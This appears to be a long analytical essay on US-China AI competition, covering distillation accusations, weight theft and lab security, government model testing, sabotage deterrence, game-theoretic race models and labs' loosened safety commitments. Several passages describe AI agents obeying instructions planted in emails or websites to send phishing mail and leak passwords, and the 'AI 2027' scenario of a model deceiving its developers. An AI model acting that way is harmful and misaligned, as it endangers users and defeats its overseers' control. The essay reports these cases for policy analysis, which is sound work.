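Chinese labs have plainly copied from American models, but it is much less clear how far behind they would be otherwise. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges indicates how much effort a lab put into collecting data, but the lab might discard most of what it collects.

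DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The September advisory accused all six companies together of extracting "billions" of tokens, so copied answers must be a tiny share of the text that Chinese models learn from. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples for one such stage of its R1 model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be nearly 190 times as many. If even a small part of them were good enough to use, they could have noticeably improved a model's skills.

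Some of the accusations are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies concluded that DeepSeek had used American models to train V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. All three came out after the original V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could only have used their answers to train later versions. The agencies also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but they cannot explain most of Kimi K3's capabilities.

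The advisory was more persuasive about cost. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 convinced many people in early 2025 that a frontier model could be very cheap. The agencies called the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. In 2023 its founder reportedly forbade researchers to distil competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the ban slowed ByteDance down, distillation must have helped the companies that used it. But ByteDance is still a serious AI developer, which suggests that a Chinese company can make substantial progress without distillation.

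Both supporters and skeptics of chip controls cite distillation as evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that distillation could weaken the controls, since Chinese developers can use American models to make up for the chips they lack. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it. It also thinks observers have mistaken copied abilities for proof that China can get around the controls through innovation.

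Anthropic introduced new protections for Claude's reasoning with Fable 5.1 at the start of September, which will provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Early results showed that the protections cut the data copiers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, the best Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when its weights came out in November, but it is weak evidence because most of its development probably came before the protections. The November chip rule took effect at almost the same time as the protections, so their effects will be hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers were already under pressure from both the rule and the American labs.

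### Protecting the labs from theft

Stealing a model's weights gives a lab the model itself, rather than the imitation it would get through distillation. The best-known criminal case, however, concerns trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, not distillation or stolen weights. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing those secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had an employee's ordinary access and did serious damage without advanced hacking, by copying files to a personal account over many months.

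There is no comparable public case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. Reaching that level would take years and help from government agencies. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

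Anthropic's measures included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. But the limit does not stop someone who can walk out with a disk, and stricter controls slow down researchers who need to work with the weights every day.

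### What labs and agencies ask of each other

The labs' first priority is getting warnings about threats. In its proposals for the 2025 Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances for its staff. Clearances matter because officials often cannot tell an uncleared employee how they learned about a threat, and a vague warning is hard to act on. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump promised much of this, offering threat intelligence and help with vetting.

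The labs also want to share data with each other. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found the safeguards too strong, and moved on to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. A warning from Anthropic could help that other lab, but competitors who exchange information about customers and then refuse to serve them could face antitrust claims. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information on distillation through an industry group, but were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what the law allowed.

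This request has mostly gone unanswered. In September the agencies called for more sharing across the industry, but SecureWorld points out that they did not say who would organise it or how the law would protect the companies. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, had already proposed amending the House bill to cover cooperation within the industry. A narrow exemption for data on fraudulent accounts would be fairly easy to defend, but a broader one could let the largest labs coordinate against smaller competitors or decide together which customers to exclude.

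In return, the agencies want early access to the labs' new models and evidence about who is attacking the labs. A lab that relies on the NSA for warnings will find it harder to refuse the NSA's other requests, although neither side has formally made the help conditional on cooperation.

### Learning what Chinese labs can do

The agencies' intelligence on Chinese labs is classified, so the public has little idea how good it is. American labs have also become a source of intelligence. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic could see them. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese army, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on requests containing passwords for a Russian government database.

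An intelligence service would normally need a spy or a hacker to get material like this. Anthropic says it shares findings from its investigations with the authorities "where appropriate", but does not specify what it shared in these cases. Investigating abuse requires some inspection of what users send, which gives foreign customers a reason to worry that an American model could become a source for American intelligence. That worry would help Chinese companies sell their own models.

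CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, does the most visible assessments. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Although DeepSeek is known for low prices, one of OpenAI's smaller models cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

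CAISI also tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in emails or websites the agents read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow these instructions. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

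CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it heavily censored its answers to questions in Chinese, but did so much less in English, Spanish or Arabic. By July 2026, when CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, cyberattack ability had become the main concern.

These tests are useful because outsiders can repeat many of them on the published weights. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. The security findings deserve more weight than the overall quality comparison, which depends on the models and tasks the testers choose and goes out of date within months.

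### Reported tests of Mythos against foreign networks

The press reported in 2026 that American agencies had tested Claude Mythos for use against foreign networks. The reports do not establish that any agency used the model in a real operation. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations even before the company's dispute with the Pentagon, so such work would not have broken its rules. It would be surprising if the NSA, whose job includes breaking into foreign systems, had not examined a model with these abilities.

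If the reports are right, the government has two conflicting uses for Mythos. Companies with access use it to repair their software, but an agency that wants to break into a foreign network needs some flaws left unrepaired, and the same software often runs in American hospitals and banks. Through an interagency process that predates Mythos, the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. A model that finds thousands of flaws could overwhelm that process, which was built to handle far fewer.

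### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A country could also use such access to damage a rival's AI project, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission that urged the United States to compete harder, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

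*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state cannot safely let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either would be a disaster for the state that let it happen. The state would therefore interfere first, starting with espionage and covert damage to training runs. If that failed, it could attack power plants or cooling systems, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the situation among the major powers.

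If they are right, a large American lead would be less valuable than its supporters think, because China would attack before the United States could make full use of it. The three authors therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which China would almost certainly notice. They recommend that governments state in advance what they would respond to, keep large data centers away from cities and eventually allow inspections. Their plan still involves a good deal of competition, through chip controls and stronger domestic manufacturing.

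This kind of sabotage has precedents. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. But Iran rebuilt them, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Dangerous AI projects are hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Even analysts who can download Chinese models and test them freely disagree by several months about how far behind the models are. A government judging a secret model from outside would be much less certain, and it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A lab whose training run failed because of its own mistake might also blame foreign sabotage.

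Governments would also have to agree roughly on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI that does AI research with little human help. Labs are moving toward this gradually, through the same work that produces their ordinary commercial models. There is no clear point at which a rival must act, so a government might wait too long out of caution or attack early out of fear.

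The scheme also risks escalation. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking first, whereas this scheme depends on a willingness to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. If the targeted lab had copies of its weights elsewhere, the damage might be short-lived and the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, with a greater risk of war each time.

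States could plausibly interfere with each other's AI training in secret, because they already break into each other's networks and can deny it. The threat of such sabotage is much less likely to keep the peace for years. Better security at the labs would also make this kind of deterrence harder to sustain, because the measures that keep Chinese spies away from American model weights would make it harder for Beijing to tell whether an American project was dangerous.

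### Theft and cyberattacks in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, combines several of these dangers. In early 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of the best model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart, but they do little damage because China has hardened its main data center. Officials later consider military strikes. The theft has kept China close behind, so when OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer model is deceiving them, the company and the government are reluctant to slow down. In one of the two endings they carry on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

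The story is a fictional forecast and provides no evidence that China has stolen a model or that the United States would retaliate in this way. It shows how a theft could lead to less caution as well as a smaller lead. The campaigns that labs and agencies have documented so far involve copying a model's answers. A lab that does this still has to train its own model, which gives the leader more time than OpenBrain has in the story.

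## Why a race can lead developers to spend less on safety

Economists and political scientists use mathematical models of a race to study the kind of pressure the fictional company in *AI 2027* faces from its close rival. These models can show which conditions would lead a sensible developer to skimp on safety and when a longer lead would help, but they cannot show what real labs do.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

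*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model of an AI race that many later researchers have adapted. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

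Each team values the possible results as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The number *e* measures enmity on a scale from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends on how much a team fears disaster as well as how much it dislikes the rival. If a government came to see a disaster as twice as great a loss, and its dislike of losing the race stayed the same, its *e* would halve.

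Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can win only if it sets its own safety more than *d* below the leader's. It compares two options:

1. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. If it undercuts the leader by the smallest possible amount, it wins with a safety level of almost *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is also almost *s* − *d*.

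The follower undercuts if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result, which holds for any number of teams if *d* is the gap between the best two.

### A longer lead and a more hostile rival

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can hold safety at 0.5, because the follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader on safety or accepts defeat. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower would undercut it, since it would expect almost 0.4 from undercutting and only 0.36 from accepting defeat.

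Now suppose the leading country restricts its rival's chips. Its lead grows, but so does the hostility between them.

| Situation | Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*d*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Controls add a little to the lead | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5 percent |
| Controls add a lot to the lead | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5 percent |

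Safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity. Enmity doubles here, so the lead has to more than double. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic could cite this model to argue that a long lead leaves room for caution, while critics of the race could cite it to argue that hostile talk reduces that room. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing, or how many months of lead correspond to a *d* of 0.1, so the formula can't be used to determine whether a particular export control makes a disaster less likely.

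Safety measures that slow development less would also help. If every precaution slowed development half as much, the leader could keep twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1, with the same lead and the same enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest directing research toward kinds of AI in which a developer gains little by taking risks. Neither side would have to get further ahead or trust the other.

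### Knowing a rival's strength

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly when they know how strong their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random:

| What teams know before choosing | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 |
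|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 78 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins unless its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even two strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close. In both columns, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Keeping rivals' capabilities secret is safer than disclosing them only in the first column, where enmity is high and skill matters more.

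*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the better performer usually wins but not always. When luck plays almost no part, the *d*/*e* result still holds. When it plays a larger part, a country gains less by giving up safety, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In one of the paper's illustrations, the change comes when a performance lead of 0.2 gives about a 77 percent chance of winning.

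The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can also cause harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the US government learned the truth in 1961, the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had built four. This is good evidence that overestimating a rival speeds up a race, but weak evidence on whether the builders took fewer precautions. Exaggerated reports of Chinese progress in AI could have a similar effect today.

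Information is more helpful when developers can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. If each sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly gains little, because its rival soon responds. If firms can hide their internal models for a while, the firm that speeds up builds a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to compete but not to cooperate.

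### Followers who take risks

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, however reckless the losers are. This favours the case for an American lead, because it leaves out any danger from a trailing Chinese lab.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that learn more about a technology over time and must each decide whether to use it now or wait until it is safer. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower takes the risk, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger to both states falls if the follower catches up.

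A moderate lead over a determined rival could therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a very long lead. Export controls might create this danger by leaving China behind but still capable enough to gamble on safety. The danger would also require China to be very hostile and to care a great deal about winning, and there is little public evidence that Beijing is racing for superintelligence.

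Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire. When a risky technology becomes somewhat safer, states may use it sooner or choose a more powerful version, which can cancel the safety benefit. This happens when competitors have so far held back from the riskiest versions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues considered what happens if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Being careful then protects each side less, because its rival may still have an accident. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.8 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, their formula implies that safety falls by up to 40 percent.

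### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to race, because even a country racing alone would risk war or losing control of its own system.

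Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the following payoffs to a country, which depend on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table lists the payoffs in an unusual order. If they were read in the usual order, holding back would be the better choice in every case, and the game would not be a trust dilemma.

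With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the numbers are only illustrative, and they make restraint look easy. If racing alone were worth 9 and racing together were worth 5, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would need to be more than 83 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore about how good it would be to win alone, which depends mainly on the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI.

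*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that assumption, if safety work slows a country down, any unilateral pause makes it less secure. But the formula leaves out the possibility of disaster. The defence of this omission is that governments fear defeat now and loss of control only later, which may well be how some officials think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enthusiasts may overestimate the benefit of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger, which is sensible because the answer depends heavily on them.

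Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, allow for both kinds of game. Two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning and the cost of a catastrophe, there are four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause because a catastrophe would be too costly.
- Both race because each fears that the other will win. This is most likely when they are close together.
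- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but otherwise they race.
- The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.

The last outcome is a problem for anyone who hopes a lead will give developers more time. The leader can be careful, but its caution gives the follower an opportunity. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Even so, they accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a pause that both states would want. Their forecast depends on politics as well as mathematics, because they expect more room for a pause as leaders become more worried about losing control.

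Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for companies. If disaster is unlikely, both firms race. If disaster is likely enough, both pace themselves out of self-interest. At probabilities in between, either result is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can stop for good but suspect that a rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster comes. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early.

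Two lab leaders have described their position as a trust problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to have. Such statements are easy to make, since neither man expected the condition to be met, but they are at least inconsistent with the idea that each lab wants to race whatever the others do.

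### A disaster that hurts everyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse disaster may not make players more careful. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and a disaster ruins both of them whoever caused it. Each player expects its rival to deploy even if it waits, so waiting gives it no protection. Since it faces the same potential loss from disaster either way, only the prize affects its choice. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose on average, and the range of cases in which this happens grows as the disaster gets worse.

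In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the size of a disaster still affects a lab's choice, because a follower that spends less on safety than the leader makes a disaster more likely. The two models differ on whether holding back reduces the total danger. Tan's reasoning is hard to reject if a lab is convinced that a rival will release an equally dangerous system a month later, but the size of the disaster matters again if the rival would be more careful or would also wait.

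Tan notes that cooperation was stable in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) when a disaster would be harmful enough. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the earlier model covers players who have not yet started to race. Tan's model therefore fits competition among commercial labs better than it fits relations between the US and China, at least if China's government has not committed itself to superintelligence.

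Not every AI accident would hurt everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors assume a disaster affects all firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the developer who ignores safety bears the risk. Loss of control of a superintelligence fits the first assumption. A model that leaks customers' data or breaks into another company's network fits the second better, because its developer can face lawsuits and lose business.

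Tan therefore proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause, or making the winner share the prize. A company cannot pay damages after a disaster that destroys it and the courts. Tan replies that a developer cannot tell before deployment whether a failure would be small or total, so liability for smaller accidents should discourage both. This works only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of failure. Testing and monitoring plausibly do, but it is uncertain whether they would work on a system that behaves well until it is powerful.

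### Several labs in one country

Most models of international races treat each state as a single player. This assumption fits a secret government project better than the American AI industry, in which several labs compete with each other as well as with China. When everyone's capability is known, the formula *d*/*e* depends on the gap between the best two teams. If both are American, restricting China's chips doesn't change that gap. A US lead of several months over China doesn't reduce the pressure on an American lab whose closest domestic competitor is a few weeks behind.

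Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry invests more in speed and less in safety. Above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects to end up worse off. By this reasoning, fewer and larger labs would be safer, but having fewer labs would also concentrate power and might protect the largest companies from competition.

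*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI progresses from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing top human scientists. Each lab has reason to go too fast because it wants the commercial prize for arriving early and bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

| | Three labs racing | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
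| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75 percent | 4.1 percent |

Gan calculated how much of the difference in risk comes from the prize. Removing the prize before the other cause eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference. When the results for both orders of removal are averaged, the prize accounts for 65 percent. That average would be 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent rather than 75 percent.

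When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, so the benefit is much smaller than under a common rule. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, five times the assumed level, the chance of catastrophe in this model would still be 53.6 percent. The White House accord would not slow the race in the model either, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

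These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The paper therefore cannot show that competition really is that strong. Its more useful finding is that going slowly reduces the risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime, because a slower lab spends longer running dangerous models.

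### Second place and the cost of safety

The simplest models also assume that one team wins everything, but companies now sell competing AI systems. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firm that is behind still earns money. A developer that would do well in second place has less reason to take risks, which amounts to a lower *e* in the original model. But if AI that improves itself would turn a small lead into lasting dominance, second place might be worth very little. Whether or not they are right, officials who describe the contest that way strengthen the incentive to cut corners on safety.

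The assumption that safety always slows development is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage developers to invest in it. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, a forum discussion of the 2013 paper, suggested that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective. For example, a bank would not want an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email, so a lab that fixes this gains customers.

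Customers are much less likely to reward work on dangers that no current product has, such as a future model that hides its aims from its developers. They cannot easily tell whether a lab has done this work well, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Some precautions also make a product worse, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did for programmers. The race models are therefore most convincing for precautions that mainly protect outsiders and either take time or annoy customers. A lab could neglect these precautions even while spending more on safety in total.

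### Experiments with human players

In models, players calculate their best move, but people often don't do this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

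The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. The prize may partly explain this. Against someone who plays Safe for nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins 100 points instead of 50, and the risk of a setback is only 10 percent even in the most dangerous group.

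The researchers found other patterns when they explored the data afterwards. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. Being ahead did not seem to make players more careful if they had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival.

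*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models as players and found that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's. Simulated players are cheaper than human ones, but this difference makes them a doubtful substitute.

The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's risk-taking encourages another's, but it does not show that competition causes risk-taking in the first place. Every participant had a rival and the same prize, so there was no comparison group. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. A better test would have some people develop the technology alone, vary the size of the prize, and let one player's accident ruin the other.

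## Evidence on whether competition has weakened safety work

Nobody can run that better test on real labs, because every frontier lab has competitors. Evidence about labs has to come from particular decisions. A convincing case would meet three conditions:

- A lab dropped, shortened or weakened a safety step.
- It gave competition as a reason.
- There are grounds to think it would otherwise have kept the step.

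Labs also drop tests that prove uninformative and promises that prove impossible to keep, so the hardest thing to show is usually that a lab would have kept a safety step without the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry, so a shortcut taken to beat an American competitor's launch is poor evidence about the effects of the national-security framing. A shortcut taken out of fear of a Chinese lab, or because a federal agency demanded it, would be much better evidence.

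### OpenAI's clause on riskier competitors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A model with "High" ability in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release. One with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

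The policy is stricter than that sentence suggests. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released or developed such a system. It could then lower its safeguards in that area only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to prove that they were.

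OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards can reduce the danger less once a similar model without them exists elsewhere. That is true of misuse, since a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses can try another model, but less true of accidents, because OpenAI's own model could still break into someone's network.

Being "more protective" than a careless competitor is also a low standard. If the competitor's model blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that standard by blocking 51 percent. The main protection is the condition on overall risk, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition. If every lab had such a clause, the least careful one could gradually lower the other labs' safety standards.

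Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said it dropped those tests because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because other company rules already banned political manipulation, reasons unrelated to competition.

The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but OpenAI does not appear to have used it. The clause does not distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. A Chinese open-weight model might be the most likely trigger, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the clause.

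### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind. It presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with a version without that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the change as the end of an implied promise to pause.

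The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed an early threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises that explanation even for a model that reaches it.

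Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the policy (2026), it warned that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected pressure from competitors, and did not claim that any of them had already forced it to choose.

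Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as RAND's highest level of security for model weights, might have been impossible for one company to implement. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

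It is doubtful that Anthropic would have kept its promise without this change. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise was already conditional, although many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy.

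They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Even so, the change is the clearest documented case of a leading lab weakening a safety commitment for competitive reasons. It affected promises about future models, and nobody has shown that it made any particular model less safe.

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over Claude's military use. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) discussed the Pentagon dispute as part of a wider loosening under competition among labs and between countries, but the ultimatum seems unlikely to have caused the policy change. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its usage policy, which is a separate document, and the company refused two days later. If Anthropic had been yielding to the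 Pentagon, it would more likely have changed the usage policy.

### What Anthropic would do with a lead

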